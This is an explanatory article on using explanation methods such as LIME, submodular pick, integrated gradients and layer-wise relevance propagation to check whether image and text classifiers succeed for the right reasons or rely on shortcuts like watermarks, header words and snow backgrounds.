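# Using explanations to check that an AI model succeeds for the right reasons before it is deployed

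## What does it mean for a model to succeed for the right reasons?

Developers can measure how often a machine-learning model gives the right answer before people rely on it, but it is harder to find out what its answers depend on. A model that is right because of a coincidental pattern in the data may start making mistakes when that pattern no longer holds. Explanation methods report which parts of an input, which training examples or which internal features a model's output depends on. Since about 2016, developers have used them to look for models that score well for bad reasons, at first among image and text classifiers and, by 2026, also among language models awaiting release.

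A model of this kind is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the function's outputs match the labels on a collection of examples, such as chest X-rays labelled with diagnoses. Nobody writes down how to get from the image to the diagnosis. Since a model could do well on its training examples by memorising them, developers usually shuffle the collection, train on one part (the training set) and measure accuracy on the rest (the test set). Once deployed, the model processes inputs that its developers did not choose.

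A model can pass the same test by following any of many different rules. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to go by location. At least three rules fit the original pictures (go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller), and testing a network on similar pictures can't show which one it learned.

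The link between location and shape in those pictures is a spurious correlation, meaning it holds in the collected data but not because of anything in the task. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a link, so it works on the test data but can fail elsewhere.

### Clever Hans

The usual comparison is with Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited around Germany in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to add, read and keep track of the calendar, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a vet and a circus manager, investigated and found no trickery.

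In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described testing the horse by changing one condition at a time. When Hans was shown numbers on cards, he answered correctly 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time if not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no human present knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total. When Hans wore large blinders, he got 89% right with the questioner in view and 6% with the questioner out of sight. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when his taps reached the right number.

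Hans's admirers had in effect kept repeating the same test, with a questioner who knew the answer and stood in plain view, so more performances of that sort would have added nothing. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) applies the name to machines. Its examples of "Clever Hans" predictors include a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs and another that told wolves from huskies mainly by the snow.

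### Why the test set repeats the accident

A random split gives the training and test sets the same mix of patterns, including accidental ones. If most of the cows in a collection stand on grass, most of the cows in the test set will too, and a model that has learned to detect grass will pass. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix this. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

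Shuffling also discards evidence that could have exposed the problem. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that people, not nature, shuffle the data, and gives the example of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would have similar blends of writers. This destroyed the information about which features hold from one writer to the next.

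Some of these accidents come from the world and others from how the data was collected. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates both with a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. It counts the watery background as a world-induced correlation, because waterbirds spend more time on water. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is a sampling-induced one. In deployment, a model that relies on the background will often be right about wild birds but wrong about those in unusual places, whereas a model that relies on the signature loses its cue once the pictures come from someone else.

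### A tag on an X-ray

Suppose a hospital's X-rays carry a small tag that matches the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. Because the developers split the images into training and test sets at random, the tag also matches in 95% of the test images. In deployment at other hospitals, it matches in only 50%, which is no better than chance. One model uses only the tag, so it scores 95% on the test and 50% in deployment. Another model uses the true sign of the disease in the lung, which is sometimes faint, and scores 90% in both places. A developer who chooses by test score will pick the tag model, which scores five points higher on the test but forty points lower in deployment.

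In this example, a model with access to both the tag and the sign would learn to follow the tag alone. Suppose that half the patients are ill and that errors in reading the sign are independent of errors in the tag. When the two disagree, the odds that the tag is correct are 0.95 × 0.10 to 0.05 × 0.90, or roughly two to one. The most accurate policy on the training data is therefore to follow the tag every time, so training that only reduces error leads to the tag model even when it works as intended.

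The test images do contain evidence against the tag model. The tag is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 images, and on those 50 the tag model gets none right while the sign model gets about 45 right. But someone has to suspect the tag before they think of dividing the images that way. The tag model remains the better choice as long as the tag agrees with the diagnosis in more than 90% of deployment images. Its reasons matter because agreement could fall below that level, and developers rarely control whether it does.

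Arjovsky and colleagues ran a real experiment with the same structure. They sorted MNIST digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which limited the accuracy possible from the digit's shape to 75%, and coloured each image red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another, and only 10% of a third set representing new conditions. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the third set. The same kind of network, given greyscale images, scored 73.5% on the training sets and 73.0% on the third.

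In both examples the test favours the wrong model. A test can also give the same score to models that behave differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models several times with identical data and settings, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting point of training. The resulting models scored equally well on held-back data but behaved differently on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe a particular weakness. This happened in every application they examined, from medical imaging to language. A developer who relies on the held-back score therefore gets one of these models more or less by luck.

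### Right reasons as a matter of intervention

One workable definition is that a model succeeds for the right reasons if its output changes when the features that matter to the task change, and stays the same when irrelevant features change. Researchers can test this by changing one feature and watching the output, as Pfungst did with the horse Clever Hans. This definition doesn't require the model to deliberate as a human does.

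Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) formalize the part about irrelevant features in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z be something that should not influence the prediction, such as the tag, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had the value z and all else were unchanged. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′, except in cases with zero probability. In the X-ray example, the model must give the same chest the same diagnosis with or without the tag.

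A model that answers "healthy" to every image passes the invariance test, so the definition also requires the answer to change when the lung changes and the tag does not. The tag model fails both requirements because its answer depends on the tag and not on the lung.

These comparisons are often hard to carry out. It is easy to change "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" in a product review, but much harder to change only the sentiment of a long document, and nobody can X-ray the same patient with and without pneumonia at the same time. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive a condition that an invariant model must satisfy in ordinary data. Where the label causes the input, as a disease causes the marks on an X-ray, the model's output should be statistically independent of Z among cases with the same true label. Among patients who are ill, for example, the model should diagnose illness equally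 often with and without a tag. A model that fails this test is not invariant, but one that passes may not be either, because the condition concerns averages over many patients and the definition concerns each one.

An intervention can also mislead if it is carried out badly. Before the large blinders, von Osten had supplied small ones, and Hans kept trying to see around them. In 39 of 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten had counted such trials as ones in which Hans could not see the questioner, which made it seem that Hans did not need to see anyone.

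The mathematics takes Z as given and does not determine which features are irrelevant. Veitch and colleagues say explicitly that the analyst must judge whether a dependence is spurious, with a particular use in mind. If the task were to identify habitats instead of birds, the water in the background would be relevant and the beak irrelevant.

Researchers do not agree on how to make that judgement, either. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. Far more objected to a correlation because it would not hold on new data (44%), because it was irrelevant to the task (36%), because it could do harm (28%) or because a human would not use it (18%), with some papers giving several of these reasons. The tag is bad for all four reasons. A faint texture in the lung that no radiologist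 has remarked on is harder to judge, because a human would not use it but it might be an early trace of the disease. In MIT News' *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want*, the MIT researcher Yilun Zhou says that a cancer model that outperforms clinicians could be faulty, or could have picked up something real that doctors do not know about. An explanation can show that the model uses the texture, but deciding whether it should takes someone with knowledge of lungs, and perhaps a further study.

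### Trust that a model has earned

People who read an explanation usually want to decide whether to trust something. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably after deployment. A doctor looking at one patient's X-ray has to decide whether to trust the prediction, while a hospital considering whether to install the system has to decide whether to trust the model. A single convincing explanation helps only a little with the hospital's decision. The tag model, for example, may make a correct prediction for a given patient.

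A person can trust a model without having grounds to. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) ties trust to a contract, meaning a stated expectation such as "diagnoses pneumonia correctly at hospitals it has not seen". A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and a person's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is again an intervention, which is to make the model worse, at least in thought, and see whether the trust falls. For example, well-funded projects tend to have both polished interfaces and good models, but someone whose confidence comes from the interface would be just as confident if the model got worse, so their trust is unwarranted. Unwarranted trust may still do no damage, and *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes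 the related observation that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

The same test applies to explanations. If a picture of highlighted lung tissue would look equally reassuring whether the model used the lung or the tag, then, like the polished interface, it is not evidence that the model used the lung.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, and amounts to trust in the evaluation. It assumes that the test data represent the cases that matter, that those cases won't change much over time, and that the metric measures what the contract promises. In the X-ray example, the data do not represent other hospitals, so the 95% score gives little reason to trust the model there. Intrinsic trust comes from the decision process itself. It requires a user who correctly understands how the model reaches its answer and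 finds that this matches their existing idea of a good process. Someone who doesn't know how to diagnose pneumonia therefore cannot gain intrinsic trust in the X-ray model, however simple it is.

Using better tests is often the right thing to do. Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, rank evaluations by how demanding the data are, from a random split, through data from a later period or another region, to inputs chosen to make the model fail. Testing on another hospital's images would have revealed the tag model's flaw at once. But developers have to obtain those images and guess which differences will matter. A good result on unfamiliar data isn't conclusive either. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that when the training data allow several solutions, a model may do well on new data by accident. Explanations provide a different kind of evidence, and the two methods work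 best together.

### From a good explanation to a decision to deploy

Developers argue, usually implicitly, that a model works for the right reasons and will keep working in deployment because explanations of its outputs on test cases pointed to features that matter to the task. This conclusion follows only if some further conditions hold. Dividing them into four is a convenient way to keep different failures apart, not an established scheme from the literature.

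*Coverage* requires that the inspected cases include those where the fault would show. Suppose the model uses the tag only on images from one portable scanner, which make up 2% of the collection. Someone who inspects 50 images at random has a 36% chance of seeing none from that scanner, in which case none of the explanations will show the fault.

A *faithful* explanation correctly identifies what the model's output depends on. Many explanation methods produce a heatmap, which colours each part of an image by its supposed contribution to the answer. The heatmap comes from a separate calculation, which can be wrong about the model. Zhou told MIT News that faithfulness is difficult to check because it requires comparing the explanation with how the model really works, and a user who already knew that would not need the explanation.

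The reader of the explanation then has to notice that a reason is bad. This step, *recognition*, can fail even when the heatmap is accurate and clearly highlights the tag. The reader may mistake the tag for part of the anatomy, or may overlook it after viewing many other images. A program that reads explanations in place of a person can likewise flag a bad reason only if it has some way to distinguish it from a good one.

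The last requirement is *transfer*: the model must rely on the same reasons in deployment as in the test environment. For example, a model may use the lung when it is clearly visible and the tag when it is not. If all the test images were of good quality, the explanations could be complete, accurate and correctly interpreted, yet not show that the model will switch to the tag at a hospital where older machines produce less clear images.

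Clearing a model requires all four, but a single case is enough to reject one if the explanation is faithful and somebody recognizes the flaw it reveals. Samek and Müller note that, in the extreme case, one test image can reveal a classifier's reliance on a copyright tag, whereas the usual measures of performance need a large test set.

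## How can explanations of single predictions show whether to trust a whole model?

A hospital deciding whether to install an X-ray model can't study an explanation for every image, but someone there could probably study a few dozen. Ribeiro and colleagues designed a two-part method for this situation. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction at a time, and the submodular pick chooses a small, varied set of those explanations for a person to read before deciding whether to trust the whole model.

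LIME only submits inputs to a model and records the outputs, so it works on neural networks as well as on random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Researchers took it up quickly. *Green LIME* (2025) counted more than 1,000 articles with the method's full name in their title, keywords or abstract by December 2024.

### From one prediction to a short list of words

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognize. In a text, these are the distinct words. In an image, they are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. The model may work with long lists of numbers that stand for words, but the explanation always uses the recognizable parts.

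LIME then makes altered copies of the input by deleting random words from a text or painting random patches of an image grey. For text, it randomly picks how many distinct words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, then randomly picks which words and deletes every occurrence of them (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). By default, it makes 5,000 copies and runs the model on each.

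Removing several parts of an input at once matters because some models can reach the same decision from either of two words, so the answer changes only if both are deleted. Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a greedy method that removes one word at a time, and the greedy method did much worse on decision trees for this reason.

LIME then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. This model has a starting value and adds a fixed amount for each part that is present, and those amounts are the explanation. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a photograph that an image classifier called Inception labelled "tree frog". The patches with the largest positive amounts covered mainly the frog's face. Inception also gave "pool table" a small probability, and the patches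 for that label covered the frog's hands and eyes, which look a bit like billiard balls on a green background.

In symbols, let x be the input, f(z) the model's output on an altered copy z, and z′ a list of ones and zeros that records which parts the copy keeps. LIME searches a family G of simple models for the explanation

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

Here L measures how badly g imitates the model near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For linear explanations, L is a weighted squared loss:

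L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

D is a distance between the copy and the original, and the width σ determines how fast the weight falls as copies get less similar. The penalty Ω is zero for explanations of up to K words and infinite for longer ones. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients by least squares.

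### A worked example

Suppose a classifier sorts messages into "atheism" and "Christianity". It gives the message "Posting about Easter" an 80% probability of atheism, and someone wants to know why. A three-word message has only seven possible copies that keep at least one word, so this example uses each copy once instead of drawing thousands at random. The weights follow from the default settings that Mardaoui and Garreau describe, and the model's outputs are invented.

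| Words kept | Model's probability of atheism | Weight | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting, about, Easter | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Posting, about | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Posting, Easter | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| about, Easter | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Posting | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| about | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Easter | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The example leaves out a blank copy because its weight would be only 0.0003. Minimizing the weighted squared loss gives a starting value of 0.38, plus 0.55 if "Posting" is present, plus 0.00 for "about", minus 0.15 for "Easter". An explanation limited to two words would show that "Posting" pushed the model towards atheism and "Easter" pushed it a little the other way. A reader can see that something is wrong, because the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

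"Easter" lowers the probability by 0.10 when "Posting" is present and by 0.32 when only "about" accompanies it. No single amount can match both, so the fitted 0.15 is a compromise. It is closer to 0.10 because the heavily weighted copies mostly keep "Posting". The explanation is local in that it describes the model's behaviour around this message and may be wrong about others.

A user can check such amounts by changing the input. *LIME*, a blog post that introduced the method in April 2016, describes a real message to which a random forest gave a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. In the explanation, "Host" and "NNTP", two words from the message's header, accounted for 0.14 and 0.12 of that probability. Deleting both should therefore leave about 0.31. The forest's new output was close to that, which showed that its answer had depended on two words unrelated to religion.

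### Choosing which predictions to inspect

One such message is enough to raise an alarm, but somebody has to come across it. Ribeiro and colleagues assume that a person has the patience to read B explanations, and they look for the B that reveal most about the model. Their procedure first explains every case in the collection and puts the results in a table W, with a row for each case and a column for each word. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of the amount that word j receives in explanation i, ignoring its sign. Each word then gets an importance score,

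Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ),

so words that explain many cases score highly. The value of a set V of cases is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of its explanations:

c(V, W, I) = Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V] · Iⱼ.

The bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a word counts only once even if it appears in several explanations. Suppose "Posting" has an importance of 6, "Host" 5, "God" 4 and "Bible" 3. One message's explanation contains "Posting" and "Host" (worth 11), another's "Posting" and "God" (10), and a third's "God" and "Bible" (7). A reader with time for two messages should take the first and third, for a total of 18. The second is worth more than the third by itself, but it would add only 4 to the first because "Posting" has already been counted.

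Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast for large collections. The submodular pick therefore works greedily, repeatedly adding the case that raises the total most until it has B cases. "Submodular" refers to diminishing returns, meaning that a case never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it.

Diminishing returns also guarantee that the greedy choice reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. At any step, adding all B cases of the ideal set would close the gap between the current total and the best one. At least one of those cases must therefore close at least 1/B of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After B steps, at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

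Ribeiro and colleagues call c the coverage function, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the chosen cases include those where a fault would show. The function counts important words, and a fault may depend on an unimportant one. The square root gives rare words a better chance than they would have if importance simply added up, because a word with the same weight in each explanation but a fiftieth as many explanations still has about a seventh of the importance. Rare words will still tend to come late, and a reader who stops after six cases may never reach them.

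The pick also requires explaining every case before choosing any, which the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes as a major challenge. On a laptop in 2016, LIME took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes to explain one by the image classifier Inception. At that rate, explaining 1,000 images would take about a week.

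### Christianity, atheism and the word "Posting"

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on 20 Newsgroups, a long-used benchmark of messages from online discussion groups. They trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to separate the Christianity messages from the atheism ones. It correctly classified 94.0% of held-back messages. When they used LIME on one of its predictions, the explanation included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re".

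The word "Posting" comes from the message headers. It appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test set had the same pattern, with "Posting" in almost 20% of its messages, only two of them from the Christianity group. Deleting the headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted a lot.

To find out how much this mattered, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier labeled 57.3% of them correctly, where guessing would get 50%. They trained a second version after removing by hand many of the words that would not generalize.

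| Classifier | Newsgroup test set | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who relied on the test set would have chosen the original classifier, as with the hospital tag. To test whether explanations help people choose better, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each worker saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for six messages, with at most six words per explanation, and then said which classifier would do better in the real world. The researchers used 100 workers for each way of producing and choosing the explanations. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 89% of workers chose the cleaned classifier when they saw LIME explanations for messages chosen by the submodular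 pick, compared with 75% when the messages were chosen at random.

This is good evidence that ordinary people can recognize a bad reason, and that the choice of cases they see matters. Nobody had planted the fault. Ribeiro and colleagues note that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not generalize. In an earlier study, participants who looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection, without explanations, didn't notice the serious problems.

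But the workers had an easier job than most developers do. They chose between two classifiers, one a cleaned version of the other, and comparing the two makes header words stand out. A developer often has no second model to compare against. The workers also could not answer "neither", which would have been reasonable for most purposes, since the better classifier still got nearly a third of the web pages wrong.

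In a second experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations, each listing ten words, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained it without those words, once for each person, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people. A third round produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen or heard of those pages, and it rose more when the submodular pick chose the messages than when they were chosen at random. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each chain of three people needed just under eleven minutes. With the pick, a chain removed about 200 words, 174 of which were each marked by at least half of the users.

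The researchers also used simulated users so that they could repeat the choice between classifiers many times. They added ten artificial words to book and DVD reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, while in the final test data it appeared in 10% of both. They then trained pairs of random forests until they found two whose validation accuracy was within 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. The simulated user distrusted every artificial word that appeared in the explanations and preferred the forest with fewer predictions that depended on such words. Over 800 runs, LIME with the submodular pick identified the better forest most often, and its advantage over showing randomly chosen cases was largest when the user saw only a few. Because the simulated user always recognized a bad word, the experiment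 tested the explanations and the choice of cases, but not whether a person would recognize such words.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

The paper's best-known experiment used photographs of wolves and huskies. The researchers picked 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then tried the resulting classifier on 60 more pictures. It labelled a picture "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

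The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight were right, but the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background, and the majority judgment was used.

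| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

After seeing the explanations, only two students failed to mention snow, but three still trusted the classifier. So at least one student named snow as something the classifier might be using and trusted it anyway.

Ribeiro and colleagues state that they trained the snow classifier to be bad on purpose, to see whether people could detect it. The accidental discovery in their paper is "Posting". People often retell the story as if the researchers had discovered the snow by accident. In an article from UC Irvine, for example, one of Singh's students builds the classifier in a few hours and it seems to work at first.

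Planting the fault gave the researchers a known right answer to score against, but it also let them choose ten pictures in which the fault would show. Both mistakes shown pointed to snow, and 12 students had worked that out before seeing any explanation. Snow is also easy for a heatmap to reveal, because it fills a large area that everyone can name and this classifier used it every time. The result is therefore little evidence of how well explanations reveal faults that are subtle, rare or unsuspected, which later experiments tested directly.

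The study's design doesn't rule out other causes for the fall in trust. No group of students answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so some of the change could come from taking a second look. No one saw explanations of a good classifier either, so the explanations may have made students more suspicious of any model rather than helping them tell good models from bad. The students also had machine-learning training, so they knew to look for spurious correlations, which isn't true of everyone who has to rely on a model (later studies tested clinicians).

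### What the explanation can't express

Ribeiro and colleagues admit that explanations made of image patches can't show some of a model's reasons. They give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out patches won't isolate the tone, because it covers the whole image. In the hospital example, LIME could highlight a tag in the corner of an X-ray, but it would have trouble with a model that recognized one hospital's machine by the overall contrast of its images.

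A short linear model also can't represent the effect of words in combination. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a neural network that correctly judges "This is not bad" to be positive. LIME gives positive amounts to both "not" and "bad", although neither word is positive by itself and only the pair explains the output. LIME can estimate how well its linear model matches the original model on the altered copies, and the researchers suggest showing users this estimate. A poor match would at least warn them that the explanation may be unreliable.

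Even an accurate local explanation can mislead someone who applies it elsewhere. A person who has learned from "not bad" that "not" counts as positive will be wrong about "not good". In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) asked 26 students to predict how models would respond to new inputs, or to answer "I don't know". For a model that answers questions about a picture, seeing one LIME explanation made the students much more confident but no more accurate. Without explanations, they made a prediction for 39.8% of the questions and were right about 61.5% of those. After one explanation, they made a prediction for 71.5% and were right about 57.5% of those.

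LIME did better on some other tasks. When the model predicted whether people released from prison would be rearrested, one explanation raised the students' accuracy from 83.1% to 98.1%, but their accuracy fell to 72.9% after they saw a second. Anyone who approves a model for deployment based on a few explanations is likewise predicting how it will behave on cases they haven't seen.

The researchers were testing an alternative called an anchor, a rule that states which cases it covers. For example, if a question about a certain picture contains "What", the model will almost always answer "dog". With one anchor, the students made predictions for only 31.9% of the questions in the picture task, but 93.0% of those predictions were right. Anchors also let readers measure how much of a model's behaviour they have seen. For one model that predicted rearrest, an average anchor applied to 4.8% of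 the test cases, while ten anchors chosen by a version of the submodular pick applied to about half, leaving the rest unexplained.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling, but later researchers have mostly disagreed. According to *Green LIME*, the most frequent criticism is instability, meaning that repeated runs on the same input give different explanations. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists instability as a limitation. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) points out that a user who gets inconsistent explanations can't tell whether the instability comes from LIME or from the model.

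The explanation also depends on the width of the weighting. Mardaoui and Garreau found a review in which the word "came" counted against the prediction at a narrow width and in favour of it at the default width, and they know of no principled way to choose the width. They also proved some reassuring results for simple models. For example, if a model only checks whether one particular word is present, LIME with enough samples assigns one to that word and zero to every other word.

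Ribeiro and colleagues did not work out how to use the submodular pick on images. "Posting" is the same word in every message, so its amounts can share a column in the table, but a patch in the corner of one photograph has no obvious counterpart in the next. The researchers suggested matching patches by features such as their colours but left this for future work. Someone looking for a tag on X-rays could therefore have used LIME to explain each image, but would have had no tested way to choose which images to look at.

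## How can thousands of explanations be searched for shortcuts?

Someone who has explained every X-ray in a collection still has to decide which explanations to read. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts explanations into groups of similar ones so that a person can look at a few from each group. SpRAy needs an explanation for every image in a class, which would be slow with LIME. Methods that use the network's internal numbers are much faster.

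### Tracing an output back to the pixels

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the layer below by adjustable weights, adds the results and usually applies a function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A program with access to the weights can trace an answer back through the layers to the pixels without altering the image.

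The simplest quantity to compute this way is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made heatmaps by colouring each pixel according to the size of its gradient. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the pixels.

A gradient describes how a model's output would change if its input changed, not the output itself. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish what would make an image more or less a car from what makes it a car. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw this difference in a network that played Breakout, an Atari game about hitting bricks with a ball. The gradients were strongest around the ball rather than on it, in the places where moving the ball would have changed the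 prediction most.

The gradient can also be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only input. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients on the straight path from there to the real input:

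IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′). The method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per image instead of one.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

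Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP divides the output itself among the pixels in a single backward pass. Each pixel i gets a relevance score Rᵢ, which is positive if the pixel counts as evidence for the answer and negative if it counts against. The scores must add up to the output:

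Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x).

The total must stay the same at every layer on the way down. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out.

To see how a neuron passes its relevance on, let aᵢ be the output of neuron i and wᵢⱼ the weight on its connection to neuron j in the layer above. Neuron i then contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j. The basic rule divides the relevance of j among the neurons below in proportion to their contributions, and each lower neuron adds up what it receives:

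Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

Suppose a tiny network scores X-rays for illness using two inputs, the brightness of a patch of lung (1) and of a hospital's tag (2). It has two hidden neurons:

- A = ReLU(2 × lung + 1 × tag) = 4
- B = ReLU(−1 × lung + 2 × tag) = 3

The output is A + 2B = 10. A contributed 4 of the 10 and B contributed 6, so those are their relevance scores. Each score is then passed back and divided between the inputs.

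| Input | Share of A's 4 | Share of B's 6 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 2/4 × 4 = 2 | −1/3 × 6 = −2 | 0 |
| Tag | 2/4 × 4 = 2 | 4/3 × 6 = 8 | 10 |

The scores add up to 10, as they should, and all the relevance goes to the tag. The network is small enough to check this by hand. As long as both hidden neurons are active, the output simplifies to 5 × tag, so the lung makes no difference.

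The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Researchers therefore often add a small stabilizing term to the denominator. This term and any constants that the neurons add to their sums absorb some of the relevance, so the pixel scores may add up to only roughly the output.

Another common rule sends relevance only along positive contributions. Under this rule, all of B's 6 in the tiny network would go to the tag, leaving the lung with 2 and the tag with 8. The total is still 10, but the lung now gets a fifth of the credit for an output it doesn't affect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that under certain rules, an input the model never uses can receive relevance.

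Bach and colleagues themselves warned that a correct total doesn't guarantee that an explanation is unique or meaningful. Sundararajan and colleagues add that LRP can give different scores for two networks that always produce the same outputs. Researchers also choose LRP's rules partly by what has worked. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), for example, uses one rule near the output, another in the middle layers and a third near the pixels. Other researchers have since tested directly whether heatmaps are faithful, but even without those tests, these problems are reason enough to treat an LRP heatmap as a suggestion to check rather than a finding.

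### The tag on the horses

PASCAL VOC 2007, for years a standard benchmark for image classifiers, contains 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used LRP to compare two classifiers on it. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes an image's local textures as a long list of numbers and applies a linear model to them. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

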